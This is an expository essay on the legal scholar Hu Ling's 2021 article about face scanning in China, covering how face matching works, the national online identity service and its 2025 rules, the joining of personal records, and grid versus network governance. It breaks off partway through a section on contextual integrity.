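# Hu Ling on Face Scanning, Identity Systems and Law in China

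## The article and its setting

In face scanning, a machine reads a person's face so that the person can pay, enter a building or log in to an online service. The everyday Chinese term is 刷脸 (*shua lian*), literally "swiping the face", by analogy with swiping a card. In March 2021 the legal scholar Hu Ling published an article about face scanning in 法学家 (*The Jurist*), a law journal of Renmin University of China. Its full title translates roughly as "Face scanning: the identity system, personal information and legal regulation". The journal dates the article 15 March and its release 18 March. Hu (2021) treats the practice as a legal institution for proving identity and considers who holds the power to authenticate people once their faces serve as the proof.

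### Hu Ling and the four claims

Hu had been writing about identity on the internet for over a decade by then. He took two law degrees at Peking University, finished a doctorate at the University of Hong Kong in 2011, and joined the law school of Shanghai University of Finance and Economics in April 2012. The university's *Academic Staff* (2021) lists his 2010 paper on real-name management of Chinese internet users, the policy of tying online activity to a verified person, and a 2011 paper on how China governs its internet service providers. He was still in Shanghai when the face-scanning article came out. By August 2024 he was an associate professor at Peking University Law School, and Nanfengchuang's *“网号网证”要来了，会怎样* (2024), a magazine interview about a planned state service for proving identity online, introduced him as a scholar whose main subjects include digital identity.

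His approach owes much to political economy. His Peking University profile, *Ling Hu*, describes an interest in the internet as a means of production that reorganises work and exchange, forcing the law to adjust. This interest led to a 2016 book on the political and economic origins of internet law, and Peking University Law School lists another, from 2024, on China's digital commons. In *论赛博空间的架构及其法律意蕴*, Hu (2018) took up the idea of architecture from the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. Architecture here means the technical design that sets what users of a service can and cannot do, and Lessig ranked it beside law, markets and social norms as a force that regulates behaviour. On this view, the design of a face-scanning gate is itself a way of regulating the people who use it.

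The account of the 2021 article given here rests on its abstract, which the journal published in Chinese and English. Hu proposes there to go beyond face scanning taken by itself and to study the particular settings in which organisations use it, partly so that the results will serve for other kinds of biometric data later. He makes four claims:

1. Face scanning is a legal institution of identity, which authenticates people and opens an account in cyberspace for them, and in this way it continues the face's old social role as a universal identifier.
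2. Authentication is moving from a distributed arrangement to a centralised one, and the information that proves identity is separating from its carrier, the physical thing (such as an identity card) that holds it.
3. The main risk lies in the automatic joining of personal information behind the scan, and in uses of that information which discriminate against people or alienate them.
4. Grid and network, two ideal types of governance, offer a useful way to understand face scanning and are themselves an application of the theory that information should follow the rules of its context (场景).

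The English abstract, under the title *Shua Lian* (2021), differs slightly from the Chinese one in that it mentions discrimination but leaves out alienation (异化). The omission matters because a person can suffer from being reduced to a record even when treated no worse than anyone else.

### How a machine matches a face

To match a face, software locates it in an image, crops and straightens it, and passes it to a neural network trained on photographs of many people. The network turns the image into a template, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. Training adjusts the network until two photographs of the same person produce similar lists and photographs of different people produce dissimilar ones. Xia (2021), in *人脸识别技术的应用风险及其法律规制*, a law article from the same month as Hu's, describes the technology more briefly as extracting features from a face image and classifying them to establish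 identity.

The system then compares the new template with one that it stored earlier, when the person enrolled. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. For templates *a* and *b* the similarity score is

*s* = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖),

where the top line multiplies the lists together number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom line divides out their lengths. A score close to 1 means that the two templates are nearly alike. The operator picks a threshold, say *t*, and the software reports a match whenever *s* is at least *t*.

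The answer "same person" always depends on a threshold that somebody chose. A higher threshold lets fewer strangers through (false matches) but turns away more of the right people (false non-matches), whose hair, lighting or age has changed since enrolment. If a railway station scans 100,000 passengers a day and wrongly rejects 1 per cent of them, a thousand people a day need a member of staff or some other way of showing who they are.

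The threshold's practical effect depends heavily on how many comparisons the system makes. In authentication, or one-to-one matching, a person claims an identity by typing a phone number or laying an identity card on a reader, and the software compares the live face with the template for that identity. In identification, or one-to-many matching, the person claims no identity, and the software compares the unknown face with every template in a database.

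Take a false match rate of one in a million, so that of every million comparisons between two different people, one wrongly clears the threshold. An impostor who tries to pass as one particular account holder then has a one-in-a-million chance, and for most purposes that is as good as never. Now run a stranger's face against a database of a million other people at the same threshold. The expected number of false matches is

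1,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1.

On average, each such search wrongly matches one innocent person. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63 per cent. With a database of 1.4 billion, roughly the population of China, the average is 1,400 false matches. Operators of large searches can set a far stricter threshold, which makes them miss more of the people they are looking for, or have staff review a ranked list of candidates.

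Chinese companies are strong at one-to-many face recognition, the harder task. Lee and Zhou report in *FRT Regulation in China* that the Hong Kong-based company SenseTime and another provider from China shared first place in a one-to-many round of the face recognition tests that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs for vendors.

Some everyday uses are hard to classify. The gate of a housing compound may scan a resident who has typed nothing and shown no card, so the software has to search the templates of everyone who lives there. Technically this is a small one-to-many search, but its purpose is still authentication, because the gate checks whether the person is entitled to enter and the property company does not need to learn the person's name. With 3,000 residents and the same error rate, a stranger would get in about three times in every thousand attempts.

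These error rates measure chance resemblance and leave out fraud. A printed photograph of an account holder will closely match that person's template, because it shows the right face. Remote authentication therefore needs a second test, liveness detection, to check that a living person is in front of the camera. This is why so many Chinese apps tell users to nod, blink or open their mouths. Ma, Yu and Wang (2026), in *能点头、会眨眼，却不是真人！AI生成的“假人脸”真能通过人脸识别认证吗？*, describe how two men in a case before the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court beat both tests. They obtained photographs, phone numbers and identity details through a foreign social media app, generated videos of the faces performing the required movements, and installed a virtual camera on a phone so that the shopping platform received the video instead of a live picture. Once inside the accounts, they sold delivery addresses and the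 contents of shopping carts. They also passed real-name checks for other people for a fee.

Zhang Xiaohan, a Fudan University researcher interviewed by Ma and colleagues, attributed part of the difficulty to cost, since a platform can hardly run its most elaborate checks on every login. Zhang recommended adding a second factor, such as a code sent to the phone. The case also shows how much depends on a single scan. The two men already knew who the victims were and wanted the access that the victims' faces would give them.

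### Why Hu begins with authentication

Hu's abstract first claims that face scanning serves to authenticate a person and open an account, the record at an online service to which the person's actions and data are attached. Much of the public argument about face recognition is instead about identification, such as the use of police cameras in crowds, or the American company Clearview AI, which collected billions of pictures from the web and lets police forces search them.

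Starting from authentication rather than police searches changes which questions come first. For a police search, the obvious worries are whether the result is right and whether the police should be searching at all. Authentication depends on more arrangements. Some organisation must have enrolled the person and kept a reference image, somebody must have decided that a face would count as proof, and there must be something that only certain people may access. Hu made the last point in the 2024 interview with Nanfengchuang, saying that checking identity is in substance a way of proving what a person is entitled to. Even a flawless matching algorithm would not remove these arrangements or resolve objections to them.

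Starting with authentication makes street surveillance harder to account for. People who walk under a street camera are not accepting an offer, opening an account or claiming an identity, so a theory based on login screens and ticket gates does not easily cover them. Hu's third claim, about joining records, partly addresses this, since a face that identifies someone at a bank could in principle link that person to footage from a street. But authentication was the right starting point for the situations most people in China encountered around 2020.

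### Where people scanned their faces around 2020

Lee and Zhou list telecoms, banks, transport, online payment, housing and hospitals among the places where organisations in China scan faces. In most of these places, people have to show that they are entitled to a service they want. In a 2020 public survey by China's national standards committee for information security and partner bodies, 94 per cent of more than 20,000 respondents had used face recognition. About 64 per cent thought organisations tended to abuse it, and 31 per cent said they had already suffered a loss or an invasion of privacy through leaked or misused face data. These are self-reports, and people may well blame a leak on the wrong source, but the results fit poorly with the common idea that the Chinese public did not mind face scanning.

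Some people objected to face scanning. Chen and Qu's report for the *South China Morning Post*, *As facial recognition tech races ahead of regulation, Chinese residents grow nervous*, opens with a guest who argued for 20 minutes with a hotel in central Shenzhen before the staff gave way. Others went to court. Guo Bing, who held an annual pass to a wildlife park in Hangzhou, sued after the park replaced its fingerprint gates with face scanners. Lao (2022), in *“人脸识别第一案”判决的法理分析*, calls this China's first civil case over face recognition. Analysts cited by Chen and Qu attribute the technology's early spread in China to the size of the population and to huge centralised identity databases. The databases matter especially for authentication, because a bank or railway that can check a face against an official record need not build a collection of reference photographs from scratch.

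### The law in March 2021

China had no statute devoted to personal information when Hu's article appeared, and two general laws mainly governed the field. One was the Cybersecurity Law, which had bound network operators since June 2017. *Coming into Focus* (2020), an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes it as the broader framework under which face recognition fell. The law set conditions for collecting, using and protecting information that identifies a person, but Article 24, which Hu cites in the 2024 interview, also required operators of certain services to obtain users' real identities. A platform offering such a service therefore had a legal duty both to authenticate people and to be sparing with the data this produced. Face scanning was a convenient way to authenticate them.

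The Civil Code had been in force for barely ten weeks, since 1 January 2021. It counts biometric information as personal information, and anyone who processes such information must do so lawfully, properly and only as far as necessary. The Supreme People's Court confirmed later in 2021 that this covers faces. As China Justice Observer explains the court's position, a business that handles face data in breach of the Code violates a personality right, a type of right in Chinese civil law that protects the person rather than property. Individuals could therefore sue, but the Code had no rules specifically for faces. *《民法典》视野下人脸识别信息的权益归属与保护路径*, an article on face data under the Code, criticises this omission because people cannot change their faces as they can a password. It proposes that judges reinterpret informed consent and that regulators write separate rules on biometric data.

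Besides its statutes, China had a recommended national standard, which companies had reason to follow but which did not have the force of law. Taylor Wessing (2020), an international law firm, notes that the standard at the time classed facial recognition features as sensitive personal information, meaning data whose leak or misuse may endanger people or their property, harm their reputation or health, or expose them to discrimination.

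The Personal Information Protection Law was still a draft when Hu's article appeared. Biometric Update's *China signals serious intent to regulate facial recognition and other biometrics* reported in December 2020 that the draft classed biometrics as sensitive and provided for fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of annual revenue. Yue Zhongming, a spokesperson for the legislature's drafting body, promised more consultation on face recognition in particular. The law passed on 20 August 2021, five months after Hu's article, and Lu's *数字时代的身份构建及其法律保障* calls that date a milestone. Rules specific to facial recognition followed in 2025, when the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* required apps and websites to offer another way to log in.

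While the bill was under consideration, many legal scholars wrote for its drafters. Xia did so openly, treating the coming law as the opportunity to control face recognition. Her article distinguishes uses that serve the public interest from those that serve private interests, sets out the dangers to privacy, dignity and property, and derives principles and duties for users of the technology. Hu's four claims concern what kind of institution the legislature was about to regulate, and they don't include a list of duties. The question Hu addresses is older than the technology, since Chinese people had been proving their identity to officials and employers long before machines could recognize faces.

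## From the identity card to the face: who authenticates people

People who know one another can identify each other by face. A shopkeeper who gives a neighbour credit recognises the face and remembers what else they know about the person. Hu calls this the face's social function as a general identifier (通用标识符), and the 2021 article's first claim is that face scanning continues this function. "General" seems fair because the same face identifies a person at the shop, the school and the village meeting, while a staff number identifies them only within the company that issued it.

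Recognising people by their faces depends on memory, so it works only for those who have met them. An identity card overcomes this limit by putting the holder's photograph next to a name and number, so that a clerk who has never seen the holder can compare the photograph with the holder's face. Card checks therefore already relied heavily on the face before machines were involved.

### The account behind the face

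A scanner replaces the onlooker's memory with a record. When a shopper pays by face, the software matches the face to a stored template and charges the linked account. In this sense a scan, in Hu's phrase, opens an account leading to cyberspace. The shopkeeper's memory of a neighbour was private, patchy and different from anyone else's, whereas an account may hold a balance, a purchase history and a list of unpaid debts, and the company that runs it can change or suspend it.

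Qiu Rungen, a law professor at Nanchang University, defines a digital identity in *数字身份的法律规范之逻辑基础* (2025) as a symbol that stands for a physical person and accurately points back to that person. Qiu concludes that the law should regulate only the resulting relations between physical people, and not purely virtual dealings between accounts. Face scanning leaves little in that exempt category, because getting into an account that requires it takes a physical person or a convincing forgery of one, like the generated videos in the Hangzhou case.

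### A clerk and a gate

An invented example shows both parts of Hu's second claim, the centralising of authentication and the separation of identity information from its carrier.

A museum admits only people who have booked, and a clerk at the door compares each visitor with the photograph on their identity card. The police issued the card and keep a master record, but they take no part in this check. The visitor holds the record used for comparison, and the clerk decides whether it matches. If the visitor has grown a beard since the photograph was taken, the clerk can ask for a date of birth, look at a second document, call a supervisor or simply let the visitor in. A mistake affects one visit, and the clerk at the next museum makes a new decision.

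Now the museum replaces the clerk with a gate that sends an image of each visitor's face to a remote database, so the visitor doesn't have to show a card. The database operator holds the reference record and has set the threshold for a match, so in practice the operator decides, and the museum receives only a yes or a no. If the answer is no, the gate stays shut. The attendant has no reference photograph to check and will probably ask for the identity card, as the clerk did. If the database contains an error, such as the wrong photograph, the visitor will fail at every gate that relies on it until the operator corrects the entry.

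Identifying people by face instead of by card is convenient because they don't have to carry anything. But people notice when someone asks for their card, and they can refuse to hand it over. An official also has to get hold of a card to take it away, whereas a database operator can cancel an entry without the person being present or knowing about it.

None of this follows from face scanning alone. A gate can compare the live face with the photograph stored in a card's chip, so the card is still the carrier and the machine only replaces the clerk's visual check. Phones that unlock by face commonly keep the template on the handset. The second claim makes most sense as a description of the architecture organisations have chosen. It also applies more to checking identity than to issuing identity cards, because the Chinese police were central to issuing them all along.

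### What authentication is for

In the 2024 interview, Hu argues that authentication began with communities that wanted to keep order on their territory and share out limited resources. They gave their members a fixed identity that carried rights and duties. Proving identity therefore meant proving an entitlement that came from belonging to the group. In his view, identity information always records a person's relation to an organisation and how other people recognise that person, as well as facts about the individual.

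A village or a work unit can authenticate its own members, but other organisations give its confirmation little weight. Online platforms have the same need on a much larger scale. Hu notes that a platform with tens of millions of users may let them use pseudonyms, but its business still depends on knowing that each account belongs to one distinct user. Tourist sites check identity to limit numbers and keep out ticket touts. When people move around a lot, it costs too much for each organisation to authenticate everyone itself, and Hu concludes that a modern state has to supply the infrastructure cheaply. At each stop, the visitor proves that "you are you", meaning that nobody else is using the visitor's entitlement.

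This explains well why a museum with no interest in anyone's name still wants proof of identity. It also suggests, though Hu does not press the point, that if the entitlement is what matters, a good system would often prove it and leave the name out. A shop selling alcohol needs to know only that the buyer is an adult, and a ticket inspector needs to know only that the passenger has paid. Some uses of the new state service work this way. *《国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法》实施一周年 全国已有4000万人申领国家网络身份证* (2026), a report in 法治日报 (*Legal Daily*), describes scenic sites in Jiangxi province where visitors can buy tickets and enter anonymously.

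### One identifier after another

For a long time, the main online identifier in China was the phone number. Hu traces this to real-name rules in the Cybersecurity Law, the E-Commerce Law and the Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law. People must prove their identity to buy a phone number, so the telecoms operator knows who holds it. A website can then send a code to the number and rely on the operator's check instead of doing its own. According to Hu, most online services developed around this arrangement.

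Accounts on the largest apps became a second common identifier. Smaller services let people log in with these accounts, so they do not have to check users' identities themselves, and user data can flow between the companies.

Hu thinks that no basic identifier is permanent, though identity documents, phone numbers, faces, QR codes and fingerprints have each served as one for a time. Each has its own problems. Criminals can intercept text-message codes with a fake base station, face scanning, with its liveness checks, is more technically demanding, and QR codes need terminals to read them. He does not expect a perfect solution and would rather encourage several methods suited to different settings.

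The claim about centralisation is harder to apply online. By the time face scanning spread, a few telecoms operators and large platforms already authenticated most people there, so authentication was much less distributed to begin with than it was with the clerk at the museum door. Hu suggests that a society may stop relying on faces, but people whose face templates have leaked still cannot replace their faces as they would a phone number.

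### How the national online identity service works

The state itself authenticates people through the national online identity authentication service (国家网络身份认证公共服务). It resembles an earlier platform called CTID, which the First Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security built around an electronic counterpart to the chip in each identity card. Both were running when Hu gave the interview.

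1. **Application.** A person applies through an app, using a valid document such as an identity card or a foreigner's permanent residence card. According to Hu, the pilot app's privacy rules listed serial data from the document's chip, an image of the face, password information and details of the device among the things it collected.
2. **Network number (网号).** The platform issues a string of letters and digits that corresponds to the person and contains no readable personal details. Zheng Fang, a Tsinghua University professor whom an explainer on the news site Huanqiu quotes, compares it with the number on an identity card. Both are unique and last for life, but the card number reveals the holder's date of birth, sex and place of registration.
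3. **Network certificate (网证).** This credential carries the network number together with identity information in unreadable form. The app can display it as a QR code.
4. **The query.** Someone logging in to, say, a shopping app chooses the national service, and the shopping app sends a request to the state platform. Away from the internet, staff can scan the QR code. Each authentication works only once, as Zheng explains in a July 2026 article in the *Yangcheng Evening News*, so a copied code is useless later.
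5. **The answer.** The state platform tells the shopping app whether the person has passed. The app learns that a real, verified person is there but normally gets no name, card number or phone number.

At step 4, people can prove who they are with a code instead of their face. The code still depends partly on the image they supplied at step 1, so the application is an attractive target for the kind of forgery used in Hangzhou. A false enrolment here could give an impostor a credential that hundreds of services accept, whereas a false match at one shop exposes only one account.

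### The rules of 2025

The ministry and five other government bodies issued the *Measures for the Administration of the National Online Identity Authentication Public Service* (2025), which took effect on 15 July that year. Applying is voluntary. Children under 14 need a parent or guardian to consent and apply for them, and those aged 14 to 17 apply under a guardian's supervision.

Platforms may also choose whether to connect. A platform that connects must not ask users who have passed the check for readable identity details as well, unless the user agrees or a law or administrative regulation provides otherwise. It must give the same service to people who prove their identity another way. Government departments and key industries must also keep other lawful methods available.

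Under the Measures, the state platform may return only the result of a check when the law requires a service to verify identity but not to keep identity details. If the service must keep them, the platform supplies the minimum, with the user's authorisation or separate consent. The platform may collect only the data necessary for authentication and may not use it for anything else without separate consent, though here too other laws and administrative regulations can make exceptions. It can also pass on an age marker so that a game company can apply its rules for minors.

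The Measures list the articles whose breach is punishable under existing data laws. The list includes the platforms' duty to treat non-users equally but omits the article requiring departments and key industries to keep other methods of verifying identity. Those bodies are liable only under a general clause on neglect of duty and abuse of power, so a bank or hospital that made the network certificate the only practical choice would be harder to punish than a video app that did the same.

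### Less data, less fraud, and a new place to ask

Hu supports the service partly because it would let platforms hold less personal data. Online identity would no longer have to depend mainly on phone numbers, and it would cost a platform more to connect an account with a particular person. Platforms and other organisations would also spend less on the identity checks the law requires.

Hu thinks it matters more that the service could solve authentication problems that used to be too expensive to tackle, such as tracing fraud gangs and giving minors a valid identity. Gangs go to villages and buy identity cards, household registers, phone numbers and bank cards from elderly people and women whose families have left to work elsewhere. They use these to open accounts in bulk. Hu thinks tying accounts to network numbers might make this harder and more expensive. That seems likely where the real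 owner has to be present each time, since a gang cannot stockpile single-use codes as it can SIM cards. The numbers would help less if the owner sells the gang a phone with the app already set up.

Many minors have no phone number and rarely use an identity card. Parents and companies often argue over money children spent on games or on tips to livestreamers, and a network number would make it easier to show that the user was a child.

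Today a customer who bought fake goods, or a victim of online abuse, can ask the platform for the wrongdoer's phone number and then have the telecoms operator look up the owner. If the wrongdoer registered with a network number instead, neither company can identify them. Hu points out that the litigant would have to turn to the state platform, and that nobody had settled how. He raises a similar question about criminal cases, where investigators might follow the procedure they already use to obtain evidence from telecoms operators.

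The final Measures contain no procedure for litigants to obtain a user's identity. The state platform may not release data without the separate consent of the person concerned, unless a law or administrative regulation allows it, and a seller of counterfeits is unlikely to consent. Chinese courts accept a civil suit only against a definite defendant, so the claimant may need the seller's name before a judge can order anyone to disclose it. Until such a procedure exists, the privacy that protects ordinary users from the platform also makes it harder for customers to sue counterfeiters.

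### How far authentication has centralised

When the magazine asked Hu whether the service would centralize platforms' authentication duties, he agreed in part. He said checking would move to some extent from telecoms operators and large platforms to a state platform supervised by the Ministry of Public Security and the Cyberspace Administration. But he said the service would run parallel to existing methods, as one more option for people to choose. Some scholars feared that a single number used everywhere would expose what a person does online, but Hu thought they were mistaken.

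The figures for the first year fit "parallel" better than "centralised". The ministry's cyber bureau reported in July 2026 that people had downloaded the app 90 million times, 40 million had obtained a digital identity, and the service had carried out 280 million authentications. China had 1.125 billion internet users at the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026), so about 3.6 per cent of them had a digital identity. Those people had used the service an average of seven times each, which is very little for people who log in to websites or apps every day.

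On the supply side, however, more than 400 organisations had connected over 530 apps, mini-programs and websites, including WeChat, Taobao, Douyin and the six largest state-owned banks. The cyber bureau counts 25 laws, rules and policy documents that name the service. Eight date from its first year under the Measures, and the bureau says these mention the service or encourage its preferential use. 法治日报 adds that registration systems for civil service and professional exams are gradually connecting to it. People can still decline to use it, but each new connection makes the service more useful and gives organisations less reason to maintain alternatives. Hu had expected its spread to depend on cost and public acceptance, and thought it would be hard to impose.

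In November 2026, eleven government bodies announced the *Provisions on the Interoperability and Mutual Recognition of Distributed Digital Identity*, in force from 1 March 2027. Part of the design moves back towards distributed checking, as the name suggests. Each user holds a private key, a secret string of data, and uses it to sign messages. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, which is tied to the user's identifier. A university could issue a graduate with a digital credential for a degree, and the graduate could show it to an employer without revealing a date of birth. The employer would verify the credential through the "identity chain", a shared ledger built on a state-planned blockchain network.

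Joining the system still depends on central authorities. Registration is voluntary, but the police verify individuals before they receive an identity. The June 2026 draft said only that the police would do this, while the final text names the national online identity service as one of the channels for verification. An operator authorised by the Cyberspace Administration runs the chain and vets the organisations that issue credentials. The Administration plans pilots in finance, tax, transport and customs.

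This is close to what Yu Rui and colleagues (2024) proposed in *数字社会身份管理的现状、问题及对策*, which they called "centralised management + distributed authentication". Yu works at the police research institute that built CTID. Yu and colleagues object to fully distributed systems because people can issue themselves anonymous identities, which breaks the real-name rules and leaves the authorities unable to trace anyone. So the Provisions may spread the work of checking identities across many organisations while the state decides who has one. Hu's second claim is more accurate about that power than about the daily checking of people against records.

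Authentication again depends partly on a physical carrier. Visitors normally show a network certificate at the museum door on a phone, and the Provisions make users responsible for keeping their keys safe. Someone who loses the phone or the key is in much the same position as someone who has lost a card.

Whether the service remains one option among several may depend on the Resident Identity Card Law, which neither set of rules has changed. Hu describes the network number and certificate as a reflection of the identity card in data, and says that the national legislature would have to amend the law to turn them into a digital identity card. Yu and colleagues want that amendment as the last step of a plan that starts with police services, where people would register a digital identity when they apply for a card, and then extends to government services and industry across the country. The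 amended law would give the digital identity the same force as the card and bring all digital identities under unified management.

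## Joined-up records and rules for each setting

An identity that works at a bank, a hospital and a video app gives all three a common label for their records. The third claim in Hu's article is that automatically joining such records may lead to discrimination and alienation.

### One phone number, three records

Suppose Lin lives on a housing estate where the gate scans residents' faces. The corner shop lets members pay by face, and a payment app charges Lin's account. She gave her phone number to the estate, the shop and the app when she enrolled with each.

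| Who holds the record | What it contains | What the holder could infer from all three |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | What Lin buys and when | Where she lives, roughly what she earns, and how much she might pay for delivery |
| Property company | Her flat number and when she passes the gate | That her wages have stopped and she may fall behind on her fees |
| Payment app | Whom she pays, who pays her, and how much | That she now goes out at ten at night and buys cheaper food, so she may be a riskier borrower |

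Companies can join their records without another scan, because software can match rows that share a phone number, for a million people as easily as for one. Face scans make the joined records more reliable. If a flatmate borrows Lin's membership card, the shop's record will mix two people's habits, but a face scan makes it likely that each row is about Lin. Faces are less convenient than phone numbers for matching records, because different suppliers' software generally produces templates that can't be compared directly. The companies would need to share photographs or use the same supplier.

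The inferences may also be wrong. Lin may be going out at night to look after a sick relative. A shop assistant who knew her could ask why, but she probably won't get a chance to explain in an automatic credit check.

Deleting the phone number would not reliably keep the records apart. Gao Fuping (2022), in *个人信息流通利用的制度基础*, distinguishes direct identifiers, indirect identifiers and quasi-identifiers. Gao argues that the anonymisation and de-identification rules in the Personal Information Protection Law can deal with information that is identifying in itself, but can hardly remove the risk that comes from profiling. In Lin's case the time of day might be enough. Say that 2 per cent of the estate's 3,000 residents come through the gate in the quarter of an hour after one of her purchases. That leaves 60 candidates. If residents came and went at random, the number who would fit three purchases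 by chance is

3,000 × 0.02³ = 0.024,

so Lin would almost certainly be the only one left. Commuters keep regular hours, which means it would take more purchases than this, but a month of shopping would probably do. Gao's remedy is to strip out direct identifiers and also control attempts to identify people, so that the data can still circulate.

### Discrimination and alienation

A lender could use the joined record to cut Lin's credit because night workers as a group repay less often. The software only has to identify her face, not infer anything else from it. Zhu Feng and Qiu Hui make a similar distinction in *面庞的荫蔽*, which compares "eigenface", a classic face recognition algorithm, with the composite portraits that Francis Galton made in the late nineteenth century by blending photographs of many people. Some scholars regard face recognition as a return of physiognomy, the supposed art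 of reading character from faces. Zhu and Qiu call the likeness superficial because the newer technique tracks people, while the older one inspected them. But they think tracking continues the old bias against certain groups and also reduces a person to a data structure.

Hu may mean something close to that flattening by "alienation", a word his abstract doesn't explain. Lu's account of personal information law suggests one way to understand it. On this account, the law protects people's autonomy in building an identity through their relations with others, including while that identity is still forming. Lin has some say in how the shop sees her as a customer and how the property company sees her as a resident, but none in a profile that somebody else assembles from both.

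Hu's earlier work suggests a more economic meaning of alienation. In the 2018 article on architecture, he describes companies breaking social life into small pieces of data and recombining them into profiles that give people new social identities. He puts a sequence of account, data and scoring at the centre of this process. Alienation in Marx's sense would then mean that Lin's shopping produces a score that belongs to the payment app and determines what she may borrow. This is an interpretation, but it fits Hu's interest in the internet as a means of production.

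### The tracing objection

In the 2024 interview, *Nanfengchuang* told Hu that some scholars were worried about the network number. If people use one number on many platforms, somebody could combine records of their behaviour that were previously scattered, and people who expect this will be more careful about what they say. Two human rights organisations, the Network of Chinese Human Rights Defenders (CHRD) and ARTICLE 19, warned in *China’s Draft Internet ID Measure Threatens to Tighten Online Censorship* (2025) that the scheme would restrict online expression and access to information and hinder the work of human rights defenders. They also objected to registration by identity card and face scan through a police ministry app, according to Biometric Update's *China toughens rules on private FRT while consolidating Beijing’s digital rule*.

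Hu replies first that records are already joined up. Phone numbers and the accounts of large platforms link people's activity across services, and he thinks digital production inherently requires this. He sees even the European right to data portability, which lets people take their data from one service to another, as a response to demand for bringing scattered information together. Society could keep identity fragmented, but he thinks this would cost more than a common identity, which also suits people who move around.

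Hu is right that records were already being joined before the service existed, as Lin's phone number shows. The service changes who can join them. Tracing someone by phone number means going to a telecoms operator and then to each platform, whereas the state platform receives requests from every service that connects to it. It can probably link older accounts too, since Nationality For All's *China* (2026) lists a mobile number among the things people submit when they register. Hu's answer does not fit easily with his 2021 article, which treated automatic joining as the risk to watch.

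Hu's second reply compares the service to a border post. Officers check a passport and record when the traveller enters and leaves, but they are not concerned with what the traveller does inside the country. Similarly, he says, the service checks identity and does not collect what people do in other apps. He bases this claim on the pilot app's privacy rules.

The final Measures partly support his view. They limit what the platform may collect, and the platform must delete personal information when the law requires it or the user asks. It must also tell users what kinds of information it processes and how long it keeps them. But the Measures themselves set no maximum retention period, and they let the platform skip this notice where other laws or administrative regulations require secrecy or make notice unnecessary.

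The Measures also don't mention logs of which service asked about a person, and when. Such a log would be equivalent to Hu's entry and exit times. A traveller may cross a border twice a year, but someone who used the service for every login would be checked at each website. If a list showed that a person had used a clinic's booking page, a labour lawyer's site and a recruitment app within one week, a reader could infer a good deal about them, even with no record of what they typed. The platform may not keep such a list for long, or at all, but the Measures don't settle this. The border comparison is therefore reassuring about the content of what people do online, but much less so about which services they use.

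Hu's last reply addresses the fear that real-name registration would have a chilling effect on speech because users would expect to be caught. He points out that rumours, online abuse and the trade in fraudulent accounts all continued, and concludes that checking identity has limits and that regulation of content is a separate subject. The continued abuse and fraud show that real names did not stop determined offenders, who can buy other people's identities anyway, but this is weak evidence about whether ordinary users decided not to post complaints. To find a chilling effect, a researcher would have to look for lawful things that people stopped saying.

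A case from Henan province shows that officials can also misuse an identity system without reading anyone's messages. Thornton's *Grid Meets Web* describes how several rural banks froze withdrawals in April 2022 and depositors planned to protest in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital. China then had health codes, phone-based passes linked to national ID numbers, which turned red for people who supposedly carried a high risk of Covid-19. From mid-June, 1,317 depositors reported that their codes had changed irregularly. A red code kept them off public transport, and some who had come by train could not leave the station. The city's discipline inspection committee removed a senior official, and four others faced punishment for changing codes without medical cause.

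The health code was separate from the online identity service, and the authorities punished the people responsible. Still, the officials needed only a list of depositors and a way to change the status attached to each depositor's ID number. Hu had warned about joining records in this way in 2021.

His 2024 book, *数字架构与法律* (*Digital Architecture and Law*), nevertheless recommends a single digital identity provided by the state, as a way to open up platforms that lock in their users. In a review of the book, Nishant Dilip Sharma uses Hu's own Marxist framework to object. Hu describes the large platforms as fiefs, and Sharma replies that a unified identity would be the purest fief of all, because the state has its own interests and has itself started treating data as a source of economic value. Hu anticipates worries about surveillance and answers that states now prefer preventing offences to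 punishing them severely afterwards, which may not reassure someone who fears being stopped at a railway station before committing any offence.

### Grid and network

In his fourth claim, Hu presents grid and network as two ideal types of governance. An ideal type is the sociologist Max Weber's term for a deliberately simplified model that helps researchers understand messier real cases. Hu's abstract does not define either type, so the interpretation below is based on his other work and on how Chinese officials use the word "grid".

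Grid management (网格化管理) is a way of running neighbourhoods by dividing them into small cells, each with dedicated staff. Zhu Rui and Cui Xinyu (2025), in *网格化与基层社会治理*, date the first experiments to 2003, when some places began using it for city management. Thornton describes an influential version in Beijing's Dongcheng district in 2004 and another in Zhoushan, in Zhejiang province, in 2007. Cells were roughly 10,000 square metres and had several staff each. Dongcheng concentrated on settling disputes and Zhoushan on public services. By the end of 2016, 93 per cent of urban and rural communities reported having a grid system.

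Han Zhiming explains the appeal of this in *城市治理的清晰化及其限制*. A government needs to see a society clearly to act sensibly on it, but information about people and events is scattered and uneven. A grid worker who knows one small area can collect that information and pass it upward.

A grid in this sense governs people through the place where they belong, while a network would govern them as they move, by recognising the same person wherever they turn up. In the 2024 interview, Hu contrasts keeping order on a territory with governing people who move around on a large scale, though he does not label these ideas "grid" and "network". He had already argued in *从开放资源到基础服务* (2019) that regulators should help resources move between platforms in an orderly way.

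On this reading, the gate at Lin's estate belongs to the grid as long as the property company keeps the templates and uses them only to admit residents. If the gate checks faces against a national database or sends its log elsewhere, it becomes part of a network. The distinction is useful because Lin can move away if a grid worker with a grudge makes her life at home miserable, but a bad entry in a network would still affect her after she moved.

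But actual grids were never purely local. By 2017 the system in Fuzhou linked seven platforms, including government data, video surveillance and an app for residents, and in 2019 the party's Central Committee called for more integration of this kind. Wu Qingxi (2020), in *资源下沉、党政统合与基层治理体制创新*, treats "grid + network" as two systems that work together to combine money, staff and information. Health codes also mixed the two. They used a national ID number, but local governments set many of the rules, and one place often refused to recognise another's code. Hu's contrast can still hold despite such mixtures, since ideal types can be purer than reality, but records in a system called a grid may still be shared outside it.

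### Two meanings of context

Hu presents grid and network as an application and extension of context theory (场景理论). His abstract names no theorist, but the best-known theory of this kind is contextual integrity, which the American philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed in the 2000s. She holds that each social context, such as medicine or friendship, has norms about how information should flow. She describes a flow by who the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is and on what terms it passes. A flow that breaks its context's norms is, at least at first sight, a violation of privacy.

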